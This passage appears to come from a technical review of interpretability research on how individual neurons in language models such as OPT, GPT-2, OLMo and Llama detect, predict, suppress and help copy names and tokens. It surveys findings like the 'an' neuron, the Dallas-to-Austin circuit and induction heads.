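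Neuron 5772 in layer 4 of OLMo-7B, which is active on "Egypt", seems to strengthen the representation of Egypt while directly making "Egyptian" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze found that all three of its vectors matched "Egypt" when compared with the model's input embeddings, and that its write vector matched "ian" when compared with the output vectors.

### Token detectors that suppress their own token

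Some neurons make the name they detect less likely to come next. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found many neurons that do this for ordinary words in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU without gating. ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron has no effect unless it is active.

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens occurred. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, nearly all in the first half of its layers. In most cases, a detector's tokens were variants of one word, such as " weather", " Weather" and "weather".

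The " weather" detector's write vector has a match of 0.11 with " patterns", 0.10 with " conditions" and −0.07 with " weather" itself. A detector for "school" similarly favours " district" and disfavours "school". For over 80% of the detectors, the write vector pointed away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues thought this was the first known mechanism that specialises in removing information from the stream.

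An "Obama" detector of this type would presumably favour words like " administration" and make a second "Obama" immediately after the first less likely. This suppression directly affects only the token right after the name, so the model can still use the name later. None of the published examples is a name, but the detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, so some of them probably respond to names.

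These results may not hold for newer models. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the early layers mostly strengthened what they detected. The two studies measure different things, since the OPT study starts from the tokens that activate a neuron and Gerstner and Schütze compare weights. But GPT-2, which has ungated neurons like OPT, resembles it here, with most of its depletion neurons in earlier layers. So whether an early name neuron strengthens or suppresses a name may depend on whether the model's neurons are gated.

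### Where a neuron's output matches the prediction

A neuron can only directly raise the score of " Obama" if its write vector still points towards " Obama" when the model computes its prediction from the final stream. This is more likely near the end of the model. For the components that contributed to each prediction, Oskin checked whether the predicted token was among the 100 tokens that a component's output favoured most. Some tokens rank highly for almost any write vector, so he compared the results with a baseline for each model. In every model he measured, the rate was higher in the last quarter of the layers (5 to 11 times the baseline) than in the middle half (about 1.3 to 5.5 times).

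Depth also affects how much of a neuron's output remains at the end of the model. In Oskin's own model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the end, while one written in the last third of the layers could keep up to eight tenths. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, the output weights of its entity cells, which are in early layers, are a poor guide to how those cells affect the next-token prediction.

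Ranking neurons by direct effect has the opposite problem, because it exaggerates the importance of late layers. The later half of Oskin's model received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. A name neuron in an early layer could therefore matter a great deal but rank low.

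A model may also use different neurons to detect a word and to produce the output that depends on it. Arora and colleagues found this pattern in subject-verb agreement. In *The secretaries near the cars*, the model needs the information that "secretaries" is plural to predict "have" rather than "has". Neurons in the middle layers represented the noun's number at "secretaries" and at the word after it, while neurons in very late layers represented the verb's number at "cars", where the model predicts the verb. Names could work similarly, with one neuron active on " Obama" and another making " Michelle" more likely several tokens later.

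### Neurons as memories of what comes next

The idea that a neuron links a pattern to its continuation has been influential for years. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron as an entry in a memory. The read vector is a key that matches a pattern in the text, and the write vector is a value that represents the tokens likely to follow. On this view, if a neuron's key matched " Barack", " Obama" would rank near the top of the tokens its value represents.

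*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a layer, constructed by Bietti and colleagues, that stores such continuations exactly. Let $\pi(t \mid s)$ be the probability that token $t$ follows token $s$. The layer is a single matrix,

$$W = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} \log \pi(t \mid s)\; u_t\, e_s^{\top}.$$

If the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W$ by the embedding of " Barack" picks out only the terms for " Barack". Suppose " Obama" follows " Barack" 90% of the time and " Hussein" 5% of the time. The layer then adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the logit of " Obama" and ln 0.05 = −3.00 to the logit of " Hussein". If it does the same for every other possible next token, softmax turns the logits back into the original 90% and 5%.

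This layer has no activation function, so it has no neurons in the usual sense, but a single neuron could also hold such a link. Oskin wrote a new association into one spare neuron of his model by setting its read and write vectors. The target token rose from 578th to first in the model's ranking, and the model's loss on other text increased by only a quarter of a percent. The experiment doesn't show whether neurons learn such links in training.

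Neurons would be more useful for names whose continuation depends on context. " Michael" could be followed by " Jordan" or " Jackson", and " Jordan" is much more likely in an article about basketball. A gated neuron could combine the two clues if its gate responded to basketball and its input vector to " Michael". With an input score of 3, its activation would be about 11.8 in a basketball article with a gate score of 4, and about −0.2 in another text with a gate score of −4. If its write vector matched " Jordan", the neuron would make " Jordan" more likely only in the basketball article.

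The memory view of feed-forward layers has held up fairly well, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses it. But it doesn't fit every neuron. Voita and colleagues found some that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the token, and concluded that the role of these layers was still poorly understood.

### Completing a name already begun

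There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether single neurons lead a model to predict a surname after a first name. The closest evidence is an appendix where Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons in OLMo-7B, including several that activate on names of places and products.

| Neuron in OLMo-7B | Active on | Apparent effect on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, 5772 | Egypt | raises "ian" |
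| Layer 30, 8535 | Xbox | raises "One" |
| Layer 30, 5372 | Massachusetts | raises "Institute" |
| Layer 29, 4101 | YouTube | lowers "YouTube", raises "views" and "channels" |
| Layer 29, 3327 | Paris | raises pieces of French place names, especially rivers |
| Layer 31, 10424 | Paris | lowers "score" |

The neurons for "Xbox" and "Massachusetts" come closest to completing a name, since Xbox One is a games console and "Massachusetts Institute" begins the name of MIT. The YouTube neuron behaves much like an OPT token detector, although it's in a late layer of a gated model. The two Paris neurons have nothing obvious in common except the name that activates them, and Gerstner and Schütze have no explanation for the effect on "score".

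Most of these readings are rough and rest on only a quick analysis of the weights. Gerstner and Schütze chose the neurons unsystematically, some because they were strongly active on a particular name. They didn't remove any neurons to see whether the model became worse at predicting "One" or "Institute". They also don't report how often each neuron is active on other text, so the Xbox neuron might respond to many things besides "Xbox".

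The Massachusetts neuron probably makes "Institute" more likely as the next token. Its write vector promotes "natural" and suppresses "institute". Its gate responds to "institute" as opposed to "natural", while its input vector responds to "wildlife" as opposed to "institute". When "institute" is present in the residual stream, the gate score should be positive and the input score negative, so the activation is negative. The neuron then subtracts its write vector, which raises the score of "Institute". None of the three vectors has an obvious connection to Massachusetts. Earlier layers may already have started to predict "Institute", and the neuron may only be reinforcing that prediction. If so, it would presumably do the same after any other word that often comes before "Institute".

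A neuron that completes a name could also be hard to find. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for examining gated neurons, describes a neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer that helps complete the phrase "once again". Its write vector matches "again", and both its read vectors match the opposite of "again". Its activation is most often negative, which makes "again" less likely, and the strongest negative activations usually come before words like "meanwhile" and "instead".

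The neuron promotes "again" mainly when both of its scores are negative, which happens 17% of the time. The gate then gives a small negative number, which makes the activation positive when multiplied by the negative input score. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so an input score of −5 gives an activation of at most 1.4. These activations are much smaller than the 11.8 in the " Michael" example, but they occur on words like "once", where "again" is likely to come next. A neuron could complete "Barack Obama" in the same way, and a search that kept only each neuron's strongest activations would probably miss this effect.

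## Do some neurons fire because a name is expected rather than read?

Some neurons fire just before a word appears because the model is about to predict it. The clearest single-neuron examples involve ordinary tokens, such as " an" or years. The evidence for names is thinner and comes mainly from a few neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that help the model answer " Austin" when the prompt never mentions it.

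Such a neuron is easy to mistake for a name detector. In *The capital of France is*, a continuation neuron for " Paris" could be active at " is", in response to earlier layers' output in the stream, which may already favour " Paris" as the next token. The neuron would be just as active at " is" if the text continued with " beautiful", since its activation there doesn't depend on the next word.

### How lists of top examples can mislead

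The highlighted tokens in this neuron's top examples would be words like " is", " in" and " of", so the neuron could look like a detector of common function words. Someone who read the surrounding text would see " Paris" in nearly every example and might think the neuron recognises Paris.

Conversely, a neuron that only detects a first name, such as " Barack", could be mistaken for one that expects the surname, " Obama".

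A short excerpt may also leave out the words that cause a neuron to fire. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *locality bias* for the assumption that one can describe a neuron from the token where it is active and the tokens it directly promotes there. They traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron that fires when " Paris" is likely to come next could therefore depend on a mention of France several sentences earlier.

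A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions. For each prediction, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most. More than half the time, in layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier position than the one making the prediction. This is another reason the output weights of a neuron in an early layer are a poor guide to its effects.

### The " an" neuron

The simplest worked case is from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the next word. Their prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted " a" instead.

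Miller and Neo then ran the lemon prompt again, but set one neuron at a time to the value it had on the apple prompt. This is called activation patching. If $D$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the share of the difference that a neuron restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}.$$

With made-up numbers, if $D$ is 0.8 on the apple prompt, −0.4 on the lemon prompt and 0.2 after patching, the recovery is 50%. Miller and Neo also found 50% recovery for neuron 892 in layer 31. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing overall.

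This neuron fires most strongly on tokens that come directly before " an". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model predicted " an" more often when the neuron was more active, and " an" was always the top prediction at the highest activations. This happens because the neuron's write vector matches " an" better than it matches any other token. No other neuron in the model matches " an" as well.

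Miller and Neo also looked briefly at what activates the neuron. The stream started to match its read vector around layer 16, and no single layer was responsible for the increase. The neuron seems to amplify a tendency to predict " an" that earlier layers have started. It probably does more than repeat the leading prediction, because on this prompt the model still favoured " a" until layer 31. The neuron's activations show that it does not detect an " an" already in the text, although the weights alone could suggest this, because the read vector matches " an" and GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

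Such a neuron is easy to describe ambiguously. On the hackathon page for Miller and Neo's project, Neel Nanda commented that "encoding for an" sounds as if the neuron activates on "an", when the more interesting finding was that it predicts the word. A phrase like "the Obama neuron" could likewise mean a neuron that activates on the name or one that predicts it.

The sample also shows why one should compare a neuron like this with the model's predictions, and not only with the text. " an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. A neuron that was active exactly when " an" was the top prediction would therefore be active before at most 12.5% of the real occurrences. Its low recall would make it look like a poor " an" neuron, even though it matched the model's predictions perfectly. Models also predict many names badly, so the same could happen with a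 neuron for a name.

The " an" neuron is only an analogy for names. " an" is far more common than almost any name, so a neuron for it would improve a model's predictions more. The patching result also comes from one pair of prompts. Miller and Neo then searched the weights for other neurons that match one token unusually well. For the five best pairs, the neuron's activity strongly correlated with predictions of its token. The best pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". A less strict search had found a neuron for " though" that also predicted " however". A neuron for " Obama" might similarly favour the names of other presidents. None of the pairs they discuss in detail involves a name, but the same search would work for names that are single tokens.

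### Prediction and suppression neurons

The " an" neuron belongs to a larger family. In their 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's write vector with the output vectors of all tokens and described three patterns:

- A *prediction neuron* raises the probability of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged.
- A *suppression neuron* lowers the probability of such a set.
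- A *partition neuron* divides the vocabulary in two, and raises one part while lowering the other. One example promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

They came to these neurons through a search for *universal* neurons, which turn up again when someone trains the same model from a different random starting point. They used five versions of GPT-2 medium and measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other four versions, over 100 million tokens. The score for neuron $i$ is

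$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of version $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of that version's neurons. Subtracting the second from the first shows how much better real neurons match than arbitrary directions do. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5. The share was higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

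Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were of the three types above. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that most remain universal, especially in later layers. It also reports that zeroing the outputs of all the other neurons hardly changed the model's predictions. This result is surprising because those neurons are the vast majority, and it probably needs an independent check.

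Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five versions of GPT-2 medium, and a similar pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons that respond to one particular word in the text were mostly in the first two layers. So a neuron's depth partly indicates whether it responds to a name the model has read or one it is predicting, though there will be exceptions.

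Suppression neurons are active much more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons promote or suppress the same tokens, and the researchers suggest that the model combines them to get a better estimate. If nine neurons made independent errors of the same size, the error of their average would be a third as large.

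If a suppression neuron for " Paris" exists, its top-activating examples would probably include many sentences that continue with "Paris". A reader might reasonably conclude that the neuron helps the model predict "Paris", when it makes "Paris" less likely.

A neuron could also be active before a name without promoting or suppressing it. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium has an unusually large write vector with almost no direct effect on which token comes next. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the final stream grew, the normalisation step scaled the logits down, and the model's probabilities became more evenly spread. A neuron like this might be active before names because names are hard to predict.

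The examples in this study are years, brackets, pronouns and digits, not names. The closest to names are three neurons that are most active on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, but they respond to words already in the text.

The method isn't well suited to finding neurons for single names, either. It identifies prediction and suppression neurons partly by *kurtosis*, a measure of how extreme a few values are compared with the rest. If $c$ is the match between a neuron's write vector and a token's output vector, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the vocabulary, then

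$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{E\left[(c-\mu)^4\right]}{s^4}.$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron's matches with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the matches of 300 year tokens raises the kurtosis to about 25. If instead only " Obama" has a match of 10, the kurtosis is about 3.2, almost the same as if no token stood out. That one match would have to be about 25 for the kurtosis to reach 10, a cutoff that Gurnee and colleagues used in one analysis. We can therefore learn little from their counts about how many neurons predict or suppress one name.

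### From Dallas to Austin

The best current evidence about expected names comes from questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the question mentions neither Texas nor Austin. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 such questions. They took the task from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

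Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how much the top five logits would change per unit of activation. This estimate includes indirect effects through later layers. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a score of at least 0.5% of the total. From these, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand.

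| Group | Neurons | Layers (of 0 to 31) | Automatic description of one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | (none listed) |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The researchers multiplied all the activations in a group by the same number, from −4 to 4. Scaling any group except "State" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons help it infer Texas from Dallas. Because the researchers show selected multipliers for each group, these results are better evidence of what the neurons can do than of how much the model normally relies on them.

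The "Say Austin" group is the best evidence here for neurons that respond to an expected name. Two of its three neurons are in layer 31, the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so a neuron there can affect only the prediction at its own position. To contribute to the answer, both neurons must be active at the end of the prompt, before " Austin" has appeared.

These neurons aren't necessarily specific to Austin. The description of the group's third neuron is about words ending in "un", and "Austin" isn't one of them. Similarly, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The group names describe what the neurons seem to do on this one question, and the same neurons may help predict many other words.

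The neurons in the "Texas" group are harder to classify. The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, and the answer is " Austin", so these neurons might represent an entity that the model has inferred but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But Dallas is in Texas, so a neuron that responds to the names of Texan cities would also be active here, without any inference. The neurons might also serve partly to make the model more likely to output " Texas", which is a plausible wrong answer.

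Neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "Say a capital" group, gives some support to that last possibility. Its automatic description says it responds to "is" when referring to state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value across the 50 questions, and in most cases this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. For the Dallas question, the answer would change from " Austin" to " Texas". The description is probably right about where the neuron is active, but it doesn't indicate that the neuron helps the model choose a capital over a state.

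In *ADAG*, the same team repeated the analysis with a program that automatically sorted the neurons into 64 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero, which is a milder test than reversing them. The probability of " Austin" was 96.5% before any change. Most groups had little effect on their own, but three results stand out.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | " Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
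| "Dallas Texas" | " Austin" falls to 52.7%, and " Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | " Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cuts the odds of " Austin" by a factor of about 25, but " Austin" is still the most likely answer, so other neurons must also carry some of the information. Because the group mixes Dallas with Texas, we can't tell from this result whether the effect comes from reading the city's name or recalling the state. The rise of " Oklahoma" is also ambiguous, because the token could be the name of the state or the start of "Oklahoma City", its capital. Removing the third group makes " Austin" slightly more likely, so its neurons together act like a suppression neuron.

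*ADAG* also has some evidence that neurons for expected words are harder to describe from the text that activates them. It used a language model to describe which input tokens mattered for eight hand-made groups, including those above, and scored how well each description predicted how much the tokens actually mattered. The descriptions averaged 0.57 for the three groups with names beginning "say" and 0.90 for the other five. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.69 for the "say" groups and 0.83 for the others. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because many different sentences can lead a model to expect the same word.

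*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project on another model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, provides a little evidence. It compared prompts that lead to Austin with prompts that lead to Sacramento. After several other methods failed, ranking neurons by their change in activation and their estimated effect identified neuron 270 in layer 19, at the last token of the prompt. That is where one would look for a neuron that responds to an expected capital, but a single comparison is weak evidence that this neuron responds to either name in general.

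### Features for a word and features for saying it

Lindsey and colleagues had already found a similar chain of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and separated the steps more clearly. However, they studied learned features, not neurons. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features, each rarely active. A "say Austin" feature in Claude therefore doesn't imply that Claude has a "say Austin" neuron.

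Researchers gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and grouped the important features by hand. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. So Claude seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately, then combine them to produce the name. Neuronpedia's demonstration of its own tool shows a similar result, with the answer becoming "Texas" when the "capital" step is suppressed.

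In the strongest test, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is better evidence for an intermediate step than suppression alone, which could change the answer just by disrupting the model. No one seems to have published a version of this swap that uses individual neurons.

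In the Dallas example, the model represents Texas but says "Austin", so the example doesn't show whether a model uses different features to represent a place and to say that place's name. A rhyming couplet gives a more direct comparison. Its first line ends with "grab it", and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. These features then promoted separate "say rabbit" features just before the final word. Changing the "rabbit" features affected that word only when researchers changed them at the line break.

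Lindsey and colleagues found a similar feature for "green" in another poem. It is also active when "green" appears in ordinary text, even when misspelled. So the same feature can respond both to a word already in the text and to one planned for several words later. A neuron for "Paris" that behaved this way would be a token detector in some texts and look more like a continuation neuron in others, except that it would be active well before the name was due. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

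## Do neurons help copy a name from earlier in the text?

Attention heads do most of the copying when a language model repeats a name from earlier in the text, and very small models can copy without any neurons. In larger models, neurons can also help. The clearest case is a group of seven neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model repeat a program's name, but the group seems to help with copying in general. Nobody seems to have shown that a neuron that responds to a particular name helps a model repeat that name.

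### How induction heads copy a name

Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and then, a paragraph later, "Michael" again. An induction head can supply " Jordan" with the help of a head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this circuit for repeated text in general, and for this name it would work as follows:

1. At the first " Jordan", the earlier head copies in information about the previous token. The stream there now indicates that " Michael" came just before.
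2. At the second " Michael", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was " Michael". It finds the first " Jordan" and raises the logit of " Jordan".

Neither step uses the model's stored information about Michael Jordan. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model with only two attention heads, one in each of two layers, to find the label paired with an item earlier in the prompt. They left out the feed-forward layers because the task didn't need them. A large model may still use its neurons for copying, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in such models.

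Induction heads seem essential to this sort of prediction in real language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on made-up token sequences that they had to learn to predict from the prompt. When the researchers set the induction heads' outputs to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

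Ordinary models spread copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models tested on a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. These models still copied less well as the distance between the two copies grew.

### Invented names and familiar ones

A model can copy an invented name that never occurred in training, even though no neuron can be dedicated to such a name. Induction heads make this possible because they match tokens regardless of what the tokens mean. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

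A tokenizer might split the invented name "Vorlinquat" into "V", "orl", "in" and "quat". When the name comes up again and the model has written "V", an induction head can find the "orl" that followed "V" earlier, then find "in" and "quat" the same way. The model may well have token detectors for some of these pieces, but they would also respond to the same pieces in other words. The first piece is harder to copy because an induction head has no part of the name to match yet, so some other head has to start the name.

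Models can also copy familiar names by a second route. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy a whole name at once. Their prompts contained a random sequence of tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random sequence again. Just before the name was due to appear a second time, they checked which heads' outputs would make its second token more likely one step later. A head that copies one token at a time would be unlikely to do this. They called the heads they found *concept induction heads* and tested four models, including Llama 2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

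When copying a name from earlier in the text, a token induction head attends to the token it is about to copy, while a concept induction head tends to attend to the name's last token. A neuron that responds to the whole name would also be active at that last token, so it could plausibly affect what a concept induction head copies.

But the model may not need this help to repeat a name. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 2-7B could still copy English words after they removed either its concept induction heads or its token induction heads. Removing the concept heads made it worse at translating words and giving synonyms, while removing the token heads left it unable to copy random tokens. If familiar names behave like English words, a model could lose everything a name neuron contributes to the concept route and still repeat the name by copying its tokens. The loss would be more likely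 to show when the model has to write "Paris" in another script, since it can't do that by copying tokens. Feucht and colleagues studied only heads, so the role of neurons in either route is still a guess.

### Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of how a model repeats a name, examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, where the next token should be " Mary". An induction head at the final " to" would instead favour " the", the token that followed the earlier " to".

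Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, each a single token. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between them was 3.56 logits, which corresponds to " Mary" being about 35 times as likely as " John". The researchers traced this to 26 attention heads, which roughly do the following:

1. At the second " John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first " John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads write a similar signal.
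2. At the final " to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up this signal and make later heads attend less to " John".
3. Also at the final " to", *name-mover heads* attend to the name that remains, " Mary", and raise its logit.

Name movers can copy other names besides Mary. The researchers multiplied GPT-2's internal vectors for many names by each head's weights to see what the head would output if it attended only to that name. For each of the three main name movers, the name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Most name movers also helped copy random tokens, so they could presumably begin copying an invented name too.

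When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers from the circuit, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over. The circuit also has two *negative* name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers suspect that these make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

### What the feed-forward layers do in this task

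Wang and colleagues mainly studied attention, but they also removed GPT-2 small's 12 feed-forward layers, replacing each layer's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people.

Removing the first layer reversed the model's preference from " Mary" to " John". Removing any other single layer had little effect. But removing all eleven later layers together reduced the gap from 3.56 to −1.1, which made " John" about three times as likely as " Mary".

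The heads may therefore depend on the first feed-forward layer to turn a name's embedding into a form they can use. The copying test fits this idea, because the vectors Wang and colleagues used for names came from just after that layer. A layer so close to the embeddings would also be a good place for token detectors, including some for single first names. But the experiment removes all 3,072 neurons in the layer at once, so it doesn't show whether a few matter for "Mary" or most matter for every name.

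The result for the later layers is harder to interpret. These layers may be redundant, with any one of them able to perform the same function without the others. The damage may also be general, since a model that has lost 11 of its 12 feed-forward layers probably can't do much else either.

The study's measure of a head's direct effect could also hide contributions from neurons, because it includes everything that later feed-forward layers do with the head's output. If a name mover made " Mary" slightly more likely and a neuron in the next layer amplified that increase, the measure would attribute both effects to the head. Removing any one later layer has little effect, which suggests that no single layer's amplification is essential, but several layers could still contribute some.

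### Pieces of weight that respond to "John" and to repeated names

A more recent study, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), divides the same circuit into much smaller parts that aren't neurons. The researchers trained a separate program to approximate each of GPT-2 small's weight matrices as a sum of simple components. Each component reads one direction, writes one direction and has a switch that turns it on for some tokens and off for others. A neuron also has a read and a write vector, but it is part of the model, whereas these 442,368 components depend on how the researchers trained the program. Most of the components that matter here are in the attention matrices, which contain no neurons.

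One component in layer 3 of GPT-2 small is mainly active on "John". It contributes strongly when a duplicate-token head at the second " John" attends to the first one, and deleting it greatly weakened that attention. This name-specific component therefore helps the model detect a repetition, but it is part of an attention head's weights rather than a neuron.

Cao and colleagues also tested components for a preference for *repeated* names. They alternated first names with common nouns, as in "John table Mary river John garden", and measured each component's average output on names and nouns at first and later mentions. The score is

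$$\Delta = (\text{repeated name} - \text{first name}) - (\text{repeated noun} - \text{first noun}).$$

Three invented components show why the score needs all four averages.

| Component responds to | First name | Repeated name | First noun | Repeated noun | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any name | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any repeated word | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| names, especially repeated ones | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

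Two components that an S-inhibition head reads at the second " John" seemed to be of the third type. One scored highly both on these lists and on six short passages of ordinary prose, while the other scored highly only on the passages. In a separate test, the researchers listed 12 first names and then drew 120 more from the same 12. One of the duplicate-token head's output components had the second-highest score for responding to the repeats. It had the highest score on a similar test with random tokens, so it seems to detect repetition in general.

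The study found no component specific to Mary. The name mover it examined finds " Mary" partly through a component for names in general. The information it copies comes mostly from a component for women, which makes women's names more likely and men's names less likely. This is enough to distinguish Mary from John but not from Susan. Wang and colleagues drew their names at random, so GPT-2 small must also have more specific information that this analysis did not find. Cao and colleagues based their account on a single sentence, and they list the lack of name-specific components as a limitation.

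### Where a name neuron could help

A name neuron that is active at the earlier mention of a name could help copy the name by increasing the attention that position receives. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities. If the neuron's output adds 1 to its position's score, a weight of 0.3 rises to about 0.54. If the head would add 5 to the logit of " Mary" with all its weight on that position, this change raises its contribution from 1.5 to about 2.7.

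But a neuron that responds to "Mary" would be equally active in *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*, where the answer is " John", and would make the model more likely to predict " Mary" by mistake. A signal that only marks words as names would help the head ignore words like "store", and it would work for every name the model can recognise as one. This may be why the name mover in Cao and colleagues' analysis relies on a general component for names.

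The neuron could also add to what the head copies. The head transforms everything it takes from the earlier position, so we can't see this effect in the neuron's output weights. Even a token detector that makes the model less likely to repeat a name immediately might help it repeat the name later.

When the model predicts the next token, a continuation neuron for " Mary" could amplify a preference that name movers had already created. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large seems to amplify an existing preference too. However, the model would need a separate neuron for each name, and this mechanism wouldn't help it copy invented names.

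A neuron that supports copying for many different names has a fixed write vector, so it can't directly raise the logit of " Mary" in one text and " Tom" in another. Attention determines which name the model copies, but the neuron could affect whether it copies one, either by making later attention heads more likely to copy something or by lowering the logits of common words that would otherwise compete with the name.

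### Finding groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

The main evidence that neurons take part in copying is an incidental finding by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026). In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many different prompts.

They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen for particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's top prediction $\hat y$. If $h$ is the neuron's activation, the estimate is

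$$\text{attribution} = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\,\right|.$$

For example, if the activation is 2 and the log probability rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the attribution is 0.6. The attribution includes indirect effects through later layers. To check the method, the researchers applied it to arithmetic prompts, for which earlier work had identified the important neurons in one layer. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of those identified earlier, depending on the type of problem.

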